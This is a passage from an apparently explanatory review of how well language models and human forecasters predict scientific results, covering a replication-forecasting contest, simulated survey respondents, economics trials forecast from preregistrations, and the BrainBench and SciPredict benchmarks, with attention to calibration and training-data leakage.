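The contest also lacks a useful baseline. Its reports compare the teams with constant and random scores. But the teams received a p-value for many of the claims, and p-values alone had predicted earlier replications fairly well, so a rule using only the p-value might also have beaten 0.25. Without that rule's score, we can't tell whether the teams' more complicated methods predicted any better.

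### Round 3: a different set of replications

The last round used the Replicability Project: Health Behavior, another of the Center's projects. By then the teams had the outcomes of both earlier rounds, but only eight of the 15 scored below 0.25 (lower is better), and several had relatively high scores.

The forecasts still distinguished fairly well between claims that replicated and claims that didn't. The fifth of claims with the highest forecasts replicated 61% of the time, and the fifth with the lowest replicated 29% of the time, so some of what the teams had learned from SCORE seems to have carried over. Calibration was worse than in round 2, and the claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than predicted.

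The Center suggests that the teams may have relied too much on the earlier base rates. The replication rate fell from 55% in round 2 to 46% in round 3. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't account for the worst scores. Someone who always said 0.55 would have scored 0.256 in round 3, only slightly worse than 0.25. More generally, raising every probability in a well-calibrated set of forecasts by nine percentage points adds only 0.09² = 0.008 to the Brier score.

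Overconfidence in high forecasts can worsen the score far more. A forecast of 0.9 for claims that replicate 60% of the time adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the average score on those claims. A model trained on SCORE could easily make this mistake if the features that predicted success there were less reliable in health research.

The round also had only 41 claims, so the replication rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the fall from 55% may be partly chance. Luck could also shift a team's Brier score by about 0.02. Because all the teams forecast the same claims, a few surprising results could have pushed many teams' scores above 0.25.

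### Were any of these replications pending?

The teams submitted forecasts for 46 claims. The Center scored 41 and left out the other five because they had no completed replication when it did the analysis. It doesn't say why those replications were unfinished. They must also have been unfinished when the forecasts closed, but their data collection may have started by then, so even these five were not necessarily pending in the strict sense.

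It is harder to establish whether the 41 scored replications were finished when the teams made their forecasts. When the Center for Open Science launched the health project, it required researchers to complete all replications by 31 January 2026, almost three months before round 3 opened. It also planned to award the round's prizes in June, the month forecasts were due. Both dates suggest that most of the results existed when the teams made their forecasts. Some replications may have run late, but the Center has not given a completion date for each claim. Between five and 46 of the replications were therefore unfinished at the deadline, probably close to five.

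Some of the finished results also may not have been secret. On its *Replicability Project* page, the Center for Open Science asks researchers to preregister their replications and upload their materials and outputs to a repository. If some had made their results public before June, a system with web access could have found them. The weak scores don't indicate that this happened on a large scale, but it may have happened for a few claims. According to the same page, researchers could still sign up for new replications until November 2026, so the project could supply pending claims for a later test.

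### The part played by language models

Little can be learned from the contest's results about language models in particular. Teams could use language models, but the Center's reports on the three rounds don't identify which entries did, or compare those entries with others. An entry could have been anything from a regression on p-values to a group of language-model agents reading each paper. The rules require every team to publish its scores and a detailed description of its method after the contest. Those descriptions should let readers compare the kinds of entry and check the training cutoff of any language model used.

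In August 2026 the Center promised to publish a more thorough analysis that autumn, including a comparison with SCORE's automated systems. The analysis does not appear to have come out by early December. Repeating the first two rounds with newer language models would not reliably test their judgement, because SCORE's results are now public and the models may have seen them.

The Center is also working on a benchmark, funded by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, that will test language models more directly. It says the models will predict replication outcomes "not yet observed". Language-model agents will assess all the papers, and teams of experts will assess a subset without knowing which studies other researchers are replicating.

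## Survey experiments predicted by simulating respondents

A large archive of survey experiments offers a clearer test of a single language model than the contest did. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask them all the same questions. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 of these experiments, all preregistered and run on nationally representative samples of Americans, for *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature*. They used GPT-4 to predict the 469 effects that the experiments had measured in 119,330 participants. Unlike someone forecasting a replication, GPT-4 had no original estimate to start from.

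### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

GPT-4 played the participants, as the models did in Saynova and colleagues' test on Many Labs 2. Suppose an experiment compares people who read a message in favour of a policy with a control group who don't. The prediction then takes four steps:

1. The researchers give the model a description of a hypothetical American, covering things like age, education and political party.
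2. They add what a participant in one condition would read, followed by the survey question, and record the model's answer.
3. They repeat this with many profiles that together resemble the population, in both conditions.
4. They subtract the average answer in the control condition from the average answer in the message condition.

$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{Y}_{\text{message}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

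Suppose average simulated support is 70 out of 100 with the message and 62 without it, so the predicted effect $\hat{\tau}$ is 8 points. If the real averages are 45 and 41, the model has overstated support by more than 20 points in both conditions, but most of that error cancels in the subtraction. The prediction has the right sign but is twice the real effect of 4 points.

A model can be a poor substitute for an opinion poll and still be useful for predicting experiments. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Such errors do little harm to a predicted effect if they are similar in both conditions, but they won't always be. If nearly everyone in the simulated control group already supports a policy,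 a message promoting it has almost no room to raise support.

Models seem to do worse on interactions than on main effects. In an interaction, the effect of a treatment depends on something else, such as the reader's political party. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is a difference between two effects, so a model that exaggerates how differently groups react can get the interaction wrong even when it gets the average effect about right.

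### How accurate the predictions were

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that predictions and results rise together in a perfect straight line. The paper is an earlier version of the *Nature* article and also covered 70 experiments, but it counted 476 effects and 105,165 participants, so the 0.85 doesn't describe exactly the same data as the article.

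Ashokkumar and colleagues also got high correlations with prominent open-weight models. Anyone can download and keep these models, which makes the result easier to check later. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the article that the provider of a closed model such as GPT-4 can change or retire it without notice.

GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Pooling averages many people's guesses, which cancels some of their individual errors, so this is a harder standard than the typical person's forecast. Combining the model's predictions with the human ones was more accurate than using either alone. Some gain is normal whenever two forecasters make partly different mistakes. If two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance $\sigma^2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of their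 average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

The variance falls by a quarter when $\rho = 0.5$ and doesn't fall when $\rho = 1$. The gain from combining GPT-4's predictions with people's therefore suggests that GPT-4 was not just reproducing what people would have guessed.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had earlier found evidence that GPT-4 could match people at this. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, they had models forecast the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's aggregated forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. All the effects came from a single experiment, so a forecaster who understood its main pattern could have got most of them right. The difference between 0.89 and 0.87 is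 too small to rank GPT-4 above the experts, but the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is much harder to attribute to chance.

### The right order but the wrong size

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. According to Bickley, its predictions were around twice the size of the real results. Such predictions can still correlate highly with the results, as a made-up example with five messages shows. Effects are in percentage points.

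| Message | Real effect | Predicted effect | Prediction halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 3.5 |
| E | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Average error | | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Correlation with real effects | | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The correlation is high because messages with larger real effects generally have larger predicted ones. The correlation is the same in the last two columns because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change it. But the original predictions are off by 2 points on average, exactly as much as if every prediction had been zero.

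That tie comes from the factor of two. If a prediction is $k$ times the real effect $\tau$, its error is $(k-1)\tau$, while a forecast of zero is off by $\tau$. These errors are the same size when $k = 2$. If the predictions also contain random error, their mean squared error is higher than always predicting zero would give.

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) compared GPT-4's predictions with a forecast of zero for every effect. It used 156 of the effects that the original researchers had hypothesised, from 51 of the archive's experiments. A forecast passed if it was within 0.20 standard deviations of the human result, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty. The zero forecast passed on 46% of the effects (uncertainty range 34–59%) and GPT-4's uncorrected predictions on 37% (28–46%). GPT-4 had no advantage on this measure, but the ranges overlap, so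 the zero forecast wasn't clearly better. The zero forecast also passed on 72% of the effects where GPT-4 passed.

GPT-4's predictions still contained information. Depending on the version of the analysis, they passed the test for between 10 and 22 effects where a prediction of zero failed. Predictions that varied at random and didn't respond to the treatment would have done so for only one or two.

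Researchers can correct the overestimate by shrinking all the predictions by the same factor, which they have to estimate from earlier experiments. In a test on pending replications, they would have to choose the factor before any results came in, and it might not suit the new studies. Another approach is to train the model on real participants' answers. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, used 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies left out of this training, the best model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with the distribution of human answers. However, the experiments were openly available, so the underlying model may already have been trained on some of the left-out studies.

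### Weaker results on megastudies

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once, usually on the same outcome. These contained 606 effects, about 40 per study, compared with about seven in the main archive. The correlations were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

One likely reason is that the interventions in a megastudy are more alike. In the example above, the model separates the weak messages A and B from the strong messages D and E, but it gives A and B the same prediction and can't distinguish D from E. It would probably show little skill in an experiment that tested only messages like D and E. When the real differences are small, sampling error also makes up more of the variation that the forecaster has to predict. The experts found these effects hard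 to predict too, so the lower correlations don't point to a weakness specific to GPT-4.

Forecasting replications may be more like forecasting the megastudies than the main archive. SCORE replicated only positive results, so its sample excluded most treatments that had no effect and looked ineffective. A model that scores better on the survey archive by recognising such treatments would lose that advantage on a set of replications.

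### Choosing effects to replicate

Ashokkumar and colleagues used their archives to assess practical applications of simulation, including pilot testing, choosing between interventions, and identifying effects that need replication. If a study reports a large effect and the simulation predicts almost none, or one in the opposite direction, the study may need replication.

To predict whether a replication will succeed, however, a forecaster also needs to know how precise it will be. If the true effect is $\delta$ and the replication will measure it with a standard error of $s$, the chance of success by the usual criterion is approximately

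$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{s} - 1.96\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard errors into a probability. Take a replication with a standard error of 1 percentage point and a true effect of 2 points. The chance of success is $\Phi(0.04)$, or about 52%. If a model predicts 4 points and nobody corrects it, the formula gives $\Phi(2.04)$, or about 98%. An overestimate that has no influence on the correlation could thus produce the kind of confident, wrong forecasts that ruin a Brier score.

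The overestimate matters less if the aim is only to decide which studies to replicate first. When the planned replications are similarly precise, halving every predicted effect would change the probabilities of replication but not their order. A funder with money for ten replications could therefore use the ranking without correcting for the overestimate, but someone judging how much to trust a particular finding would need the correction.

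### Studies that GPT-4 could not have read

Many of the archive's studies came out after GPT-4's training cutoff. Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at studies that had not been published or publicly posted by then. In their 2024 working paper, the correlation was 0.90 for these studies, compared with 0.85 for the whole archive. If GPT-4 had mainly been recalling results, it should have done noticeably worse on the unpublished studies, so recall is unlikely to explain most of its accuracy.

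The higher figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 was better at predicting new studies. Correlations tend to be higher when effects vary more or samples are larger, and the unpublished studies may have differed from the others in both respects. The unpublished studies may also have left traces online before the cutoff, such as a conference abstract, that a search for papers and datasets would miss. But a few such traces could hardly produce a correlation of 0.90 on their own.

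This was a backtest with a temporal holdout, because all the experiments had finished before the researchers compared GPT-4's predictions with the results. A model that couldn't have seen the results can't recall them, but researchers still choose the prompts, the profiles and any correction to the predicted effect sizes. If they can check each choice against known results, they can end up with a method that works better on those studies than it would on others. With pending replications, they would have to make these choices without knowing the results.

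The experiments may also have tested familiar ideas. A study of whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses could be entirely new, yet a model's training data would cover decades of similar experiments. The model could predict the direction of the effect largely by repeating the usual finding. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated experiments on this bias and two other well-known ones in foreign-policy decisions. GPT-4o's simulated participants matched the human findings in all three experiments on individuals, and the direction of the effect in five of six comparisons on groups. The human results had been public since 2022, before GPT-4o's cutoff, but even if they were missing from its training data, a model could have guessed most of the directions from earlier research on the three biases.

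Using such knowledge is legitimate, but accuracy on unpublished studies may therefore not carry over to unusual ones. Lehr and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but predicted highly novel data poorly. The versions they tested are now old, so their study is weak evidence of how well current models predict novel data.

In a more informative analysis, people who don't know the results would rate how closely each experiment in the post-cutoff subset resembles earlier published studies. If GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply as resemblance declined, that would suggest the model relied mainly on familiar findings.

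## Economics trials forecast from their preregistrations

Economists register many of their randomised trials in public databases before they have results. A registration describes the treatment, the outcomes and the planned comparisons, and some researchers attach a longer pre-analysis plan. Each planned comparison can become a forecasting question, just as a replication plan can. But a new trial usually has no original result for the forecaster to consult. Vivalt (*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, 2026) took 1,459 questions from these documents and had six language models predict the size of each effect.

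The models predicted each effect directly, whereas GPT-4 had simulated the participants in the survey archive. Simulation may not suit field trials. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compared simulated participants with two completed vaccination trials and found that the simulated effects varied erratically in sign and size.

### From trial records to questions

Vivalt started with 100 candidate records and kept 39 papers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed questions from the registrations and plans, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Of the 14,103 questions, 5,307 matched a result the papers reported, and 3,171 of those could be put on a common scale. Further screening left 1,459 questions from 36 papers, about a tenth of the original number.

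The trials cover subjects such as school phone bans, HIV medication and AI tutoring. One question was how a set of pricing treatments would change the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something. Sixteen of the 36 papers had a public plan in the American Economic Association's registry, 17 had only a registration there, and three came from another registry, the Open Science Framework. Trials with longer descriptions tended to get better forecasts.

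Purchases and test scores have different units, so Vivalt used standardised effects. These divide the difference between two groups by the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome varies:

$$d = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}}{\text{SD}}$$

If 10% of visitors normally buy something, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. A treatment that raises the share to 13% has an effect of 0.03/0.3 = 0.1 standard deviations.

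### Which papers each model could forecast

Vivalt tested each model only on papers first released after its reported cutoff. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have cutoffs in 2025 or earlier, so they forecast results for all 36 papers, which came out from January 2026 onwards. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 forecast results for the 32 papers released from February onwards. Astra's cutoff is 30 April 2026, so it answered 862 questions on the 21 papers released from May onwards.

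All the results were public by the time the models made their forecasts, so the test is a temporal holdout rather than a prospective forecast, and it depends on the models' training cutoffs being correct. There is almost no margin for error with Astra, because a paper released in early May could have circulated as a draft in April and been included in its training data.

As with the survey archive, the method could also have been tuned to known results. But Vivalt tried two other prompts, and neither consistently improved accuracy, so the choice of prompt probably made little difference.

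### How accurate the forecasts were

Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations, and its mean absolute error was 0.098. The mean is higher because the forecasts for a few papers were far off. Vivalt's main measure, the mean squared error, gives these large misses more weight. It averages the squared errors within each paper and then across papers, so a paper with 300 questions counts no more than a paper with one.

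All six models can forecast the 21 latest papers, which allows a comparison on the same questions:

| Forecaster | Reported cutoff | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
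| Mean effect in the other papers | – | 0.035 |
| Always zero | – | 0.040 |

Astra's error was 39% lower than that of the better baseline, which predicts each paper's effects from the average effect in the other papers. The score is an average over 21 papers, two of which supply 594 of the 862 questions, so the number of questions overstates the amount of evidence. Leaving out one paper at a time gives errors between 0.018 and 0.022, so no single paper accounts for the result. Weighting every question equally gives a similar advantage, with errors of 0.016 for Astra and 0.025 for both baselines.

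Neither baseline is hard to beat, though. Each gives the same or nearly the same forecast for every question, whether the treatment is meant to raise test scores or reduce loneliness. Always guessing a small effect in the intended direction might beat both, and would be a more useful baseline.

Vivalt also built a tougher comparison from an older collection of trials, predicting each study's effect from other studies of the same kind of intervention and the same outcome. After rescaling to match the size of the effects in the 21 papers, this method had a mean squared error of 0.035. Astra had a lower error, but on different studies, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

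These forecasts were roughly the right size. The best-fit line between forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86 for Astra and 0.90 for Fable 5, where 1 would be ideal. By contrast, GPT-4's predictions in the survey archive were about twice the real effects.

### Allowing for sampling error

Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the reported one, because a trial measures its effect on a limited sample. Write $f$ for the forecast, $\theta$ for the true effect and $u$ for the trial's sampling error, so that the reported effect is $\theta + u$. If $u$ averages zero and is unrelated to the forecast, then

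$$E[(f - \theta - u)^2] = E[(f-\theta)^2] + E[u^2]$$

Trials usually report standard errors, which give an estimate of the last term. Subtracting it leaves the error in predicting the true effect.

Vivalt could adjust for sampling error on 538 questions from 19 papers, which lowered Astra's error from 0.024 to 0.015. Subtracting the same amount, roughly 0.009, from the zero forecast's error lowers it from 0.047 to about 0.039. Astra's error is therefore about 60% lower than the zero forecast's after the adjustment, compared with 50% before it.

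The adjustment doesn't work for a model that has read the results. A model that repeated every published estimate would score 0 before the adjustment and about −0.009 after it, but a squared error can't be negative. Astra's score is far from −0.009, so it can't have repeated most of the results, but it could have memorised a few.

An adjusted error of 0.015 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.12 standard deviations, which can change whether a replication is likely to succeed. SCORE's median replication found a correlation of 0.10, or about 0.2 standard deviations in a study comparing two equal groups. If a replication has a standard error of 0.05, a true effect of 0.20 gives it a 98% chance of success by the usual criterion. A true effect 0.12 lower, at 0.08, gives it only a 36% chance.

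The models also gave a range for each effect, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which should contain the reported result 80% of the time. For five models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. For GPT-5.1 the figure was 65%, the only shortfall too large to attribute to chance. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so the widths gave some indication of which effects were hard to predict.

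### What the leakage checks could miss

The models had no web access or other tools, so they couldn't look up the papers while forecasting. To guard against leakage through training, Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in companion papers, seminar abstracts, authors' websites and press coverage, and excluded the whole paper if any of its results had come out early. The search found several early disclosures, including presentation slides and a programme report. But it could have missed results that were in the training data, such as those in a draft that was later taken down.

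The models also had instructions to flag any result they recalled. They flagged some of the papers that Vivalt had excluded, which suggests that the check can work, and none of the 39 that remained. A model could still use a leaked result without recognising it as a memory. Vivalt argues that models from different companies would all have to miss a leak, but this is less reassuring for Astra, the only one of the six that could have been trained on results released between February and April 2026.

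*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), an audit of forecasts about Phase 3 cancer trials, separately asks a model whether it recognises a trial from its design, without the title or registry number. Another prompt gives the model the registry number and tells it to use whatever it remembers in its forecast. Comparing these forecasts with ordinary ones can show how much a model gains when the prompt encourages recall.

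As a last check, Vivalt removed each model's best-predicted papers, up to about half of the sample, in case leakage had made them easy to predict. On the remaining papers, every model's forecasts were still more accurate than using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast. This harsh test should remove papers whose results a model had memorised exactly. It is less likely to remove papers where a leak revealed only the direction of an effect, since the model could still be well off on its size. Some of the papers it removes may instead have had tiny effects, which are easy to predict with forecasts near zero.

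Late leaks into Astra's training data can't explain most of its accuracy. Opus 4.6's training data ended in August 2025, at least eight months before any of the 21 latest papers came out, yet its error was only 0.0013 higher than Astra's. Repeating a run can change a score by more than that. When Vivalt ran the same prompts again, Fable 5's error on the 32 papers fell by 0.0027. Leaks could explain Astra's small lead, but so could greater capability or recency, and these scores can't distinguish between those explanations.

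### How the questions could favour the models

All six models read the same protocols, so comparing old and new models can't show whether the documents themselves contain hints about the results. Researchers can revise a registration after they have data. The plan for a trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, is dated 13 May 2026, two years after the trial was first registered, and it included statistics on the actual sample and how much students used the tutor. Vivalt removed the completed tables before the models wrote any questions, and an audit found no main results in the supplied documents. Even without numbers, researchers who know which outcome changed might describe it more fully or place it more prominently.

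The Khanmigo trial supplies only two questions, but for some other trials the forecasters saw results from a pilot, a small early version of the study. The plan for an experiment on nursing-home admissions, for example, reported racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in its pilot. Forecasting with pilot results is more like predicting a replication than predicting a new effect. Two papers supply most of the 862 questions, and the plans for both included pilot findings.

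Vivalt repeated the analysis without papers that had pilot findings, made-up example results or statistics that needed removing, which left 16 papers and 235 questions. Astra's error rose to 0.025, but the error from using the average effect in other papers as the forecast also rose, to 0.042, so Astra's error was still about 40% lower. Pilots are therefore unlikely to explain the main result. The analysis doesn't rule out subtler revisions to the plans, and a stricter test would use the last version of each plan from before data collection.

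Selection is harder to assess. Nearly two-thirds of the original questions had no matching result in the papers. If authors tend to leave out outcomes that didn't change, the remaining questions will include too many large effects, and the zero forecast will look worse than it would on all the planned outcomes. Replications have less of this problem when the team specifies a single main test in advance and reports it whatever the result.

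The reviewing model, Astra, may also have been trained on some of the results, because 15 of the 36 papers came out before May 2026. Its review could then have favoured questions with clear answers. Vivalt's averages show little sign of this for the 11 papers from February to April. GPT-5.5's error was about 37% lower than the zero forecast's on those papers and 42% lower on the 21 later ones.

GPT-5.5's error on the four January papers, by contrast, was about 92% lower. GPT-5.1's was 88% lower despite a training cutoff 15 months earlier, so leakage into training is an unlikely explanation. These papers may have had large effects that were easy to anticipate, and the selection of questions could also have helped.

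Astra's cutoff prevents this problem for the 21 latest papers only during the review. Opus 5 proposed the questions, and Vivalt's table lists cutoffs only for the six forecasting models. If Opus 5's training data ran past April, it may have been trained on some of the later results before it proposed the questions.

### The human record

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite others to predict their findings. The projects date from 2020 to 2024 and drew 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

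On average, people overestimated the effects, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, while expertise in the study's own field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate. This result compares different people, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that a model's errors tended to be larger on questions where it gave wider ranges.

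The tasks also differed. People typically answered a 5-to-20-minute survey written by the researchers running the study, while the models read the registration or plan and answered up to 319 questions about a single trial. The two records also cover different studies, so they can't show whether Astra or a group of economists would forecast better.

A clear advantage of the human forecasts is that the platform can collect them before anyone knows the results. The *Journal of Development Economics*, for example, encourages researchers whose studies it has accepted in advance to post those studies on the platform before outcome data are available.

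### Trials that have not reported yet

The Agency Fund plans a similar test of language models, the *Prediction Tournament*. Entrants are due to receive the pre-analysis plans of ongoing social science trials in December 2026 and submit forecasts by March 2027. The organisers, who include the Social Science Prediction Platform, expect the results between March and December 2027. They will drop any study whose results are shared before the deadline, and entrants who may know unpublished results must say so. *CT Open* (2026) is a comparable live platform for predicting the outcomes of clinical trials.

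A model's training cutoff matters much less in this design because the results should not be public when the forecasts close. But many of the trials may already have data by then, especially those that report in spring 2027, so the test would rely on the researchers keeping the outcomes private.

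## Tests built from recent papers in the natural sciences

Laboratory experiments rarely have a public plan like the ones Vivalt used. Two benchmarks for the natural sciences therefore use finished papers with the results removed or altered, and models and human experts have to work out what happened. Their findings seem to disagree. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, reported that models averaged 81% on the BrainBench test, compared with 63% for neuroscientists. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, gave much newer models 405 questions from physics, biology and chemistry, and the best model scored 25%, compared with 20% for experts.

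### BrainBench: choosing the real abstract

BrainBench's main set has 200 items, each based on an abstract that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions. The test-taker has to pick the original.

Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 100 items, and their instructions to it include a short example. The original version of the example reports enhanced LTP (a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons) and deficits in LTD (a lasting decrease). The altered version reports impaired LTP and enhanced LTD.

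The researchers didn't ask the models which version was real. They measured each version's perplexity, which is how surprising the model finds a text. For a text of $t$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. A diagram in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) shows an original with a perplexity of 1.459 and an altered version with 2.173, so the model is right. The gap of 0.714 serves as a measure of its confidence.

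The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the 171 neuroscientists' average of 63.4%. The human average rose to 66.2% when only the fifth of people who rated their expertise highest on each item were counted. The gap between models and people depends partly on who writes the items. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* used the items written by GPT-4 because the gap was smaller on them.

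The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences with altered results, so they were using the rest of the abstract. But scientists write abstracts after they know their results, and the opening sentences may hint at them. A plan written before data collection can't contain such hints. The text after the altered words also affects which version a model prefers. On some items, a model preferred the wrong version at the first altered word and the right one by the end.

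*Beyond Human-Like Processing* reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench, even though the conclusions came before the methods in their training data. A high score therefore doesn't require reasoning from a method to its likely result. A model may only need to learn which statements tend to appear together in neuroscience papers.

### Had the models read the abstracts?

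Luo and colleagues checked for memorised text by comparing each passage's perplexity with how well zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. If a passage has low perplexity, meaning the model predicts it well, but zlib can't shrink it much, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address, which a training set would contain many times, showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't.

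This is weaker evidence than it seems. For some models, the researchers knew which scientific papers were in the training data, and the check gave similar values for those papers and for papers outside it. The check can detect that a famous speech was in the training data, but it could easily miss an abstract that appeared there only once.

The dates are better evidence. Luo and colleagues list training cutoffs of July 2022 for Galactica, September 2022 for Llama 2 and December 2022 for Falcon, all before the abstracts came out. Mistral's cutoff is unknown. An article from early 2023 could have circulated as a preprint in 2022, but the earlier items were no easier for the models. For the three largest, the correlations between publication date and difficulty were between −0.03 and 0.03.

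The researchers also trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints. The largest, with 774 million parameters, scored 72%. This is still higher than the neuroscientists' score, and recall of the test abstracts can't explain it.

### SciPredict: saying what happened

For SciPredict, specialists wrote questions about experiments in 33 subfields. Half of the questions came from biology, a quarter from physics and a quarter from chemistry. The specialists used only papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. The models received a description of the experiment and its measurements, with web search turned off.

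One multiple-choice question is about a study in which researchers compared two species of monkey, using 23 white-faced capuchins and 20 brown capuchins. They measured social tolerance by how many animals would feed close together, and problem-solving with three puzzle boxes that held food. The four options are that the species are equal on both measures, or that white-faced capuchins are higher on both, lower on both, or higher on tolerance and lower on problem-solving. In the study, white-faced capuchins were lower on both.

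The other two formats offer no options. A free-form question asks for a description of the result, which a language model then grades against a list of criteria. A numerical question asks for a value, which has to fall within a set range. Sehwag and colleagues tested 15 models, and the overall scores ran from about 14% to 26%. The table gives three of the leading models' scores without any added background information:

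| Format | Share of questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 40% | 36.2% | 33.5% | 28.8% | 26.5% |
| Free-form | 32% | 22.4% | 17.8% | 17.3% | 22.1% |
| Numerical | 28% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 8.9% |
| All | 100% | 25.3% | 23.1% | 20.6% | 20.2% |

Background notes compiled by specialists raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Some of these notes come close to giving the answer. The notes for the capuchin question, for example, mention that brown capuchins show notable social tolerance and use tools. Notes that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered their scores.

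### How much the format matters

The clearest evidence on the effect of question format comes from SciPredict. Sehwag and colleagues rewrote its multiple-choice questions as free-form questions about the same experiments, and accuracy fell for nearly all the models. Part of the models' apparent skill at prediction is therefore skill at recognising the best of several options.

Strict grading, which requires an answer to meet every criterion, lowers the free-form scores further. One question, on how switching dopamine inputs on or off in two parts of a mouse's amygdala affects the unlearning of fear, has seven criteria. A forecaster with an independent 80% chance of meeting each one would meet all seven 21% of the time (0.8⁷). With partial credit, Gemini 3 Pro's free-form score rises from 22% to 38%, and the experts' score rises from 22% to 36%.

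Numerical answers are also marked either right or wrong, and the accepted margin of error varies a lot between questions. A question on the drift of an optical device accepts answers from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels, or 10% either side of the result. Another, on a time constant in a light-driven electrode, accepts 0.0022 ± 0.002 seconds, so the highest accepted answer is 21 times the lowest. Vivalt's test of economics forecasts avoids this problem by scoring errors by their size.

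Random guessing gives 50% on BrainBench and 25% to 33% on SciPredict's multiple-choice questions, which have three or four options. In a simple model of the effect of extra options, a forecaster scores each option's plausibility with normally distributed error, and the true option scores higher on average. A forecaster that picks the right one of two options 81% of the time would then pick the right one of four about 63% of the time. The best SciPredict score was 36%, so the number of options explains only part of the gap.

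The same calculation turns the neuroscientists' 63% into about 39%, but SciPredict's experts got 26.5%, so people also did worse than the change in the number of options would predict. This suggests that SciPredict's questions are harder, its experts are less well matched to them, or both. SciPredict's reviewers checked that the wrong options were scientifically plausible, while a BrainBench item only needs one altered result that fits the rest of the abstract.

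Differences in field are unlikely to explain much of the gap between BrainBench and SciPredict. Neuroscience is only a small part of SciPredict, but Gemini 3 Pro scored between 24% and 26% in each of biology, chemistry and physics. The age of the models would favour SciPredict, whose models are about two years newer. The answer format may matter more, since BrainBench compares probabilities inside the model while SciPredict asks for an answer in words. Chat-tuned models did 2 to 4 percentage points worse than their untuned versions on BrainBench, but the researchers scored both by perplexity, so this doesn't show how the models would have done if asked directly. Separating these causes would require running the same models on the same experiments in both formats.

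Neither score is much evidence that a model can predict whether findings will replicate. Both tests measure how well a model predicts what a paper reported, whether or not the finding is true. Every claim in a replication project has already appeared in a paper, so being able to tell published results from invented ones wouldn't help a model identify the claims that will replicate.

### A weak human baseline

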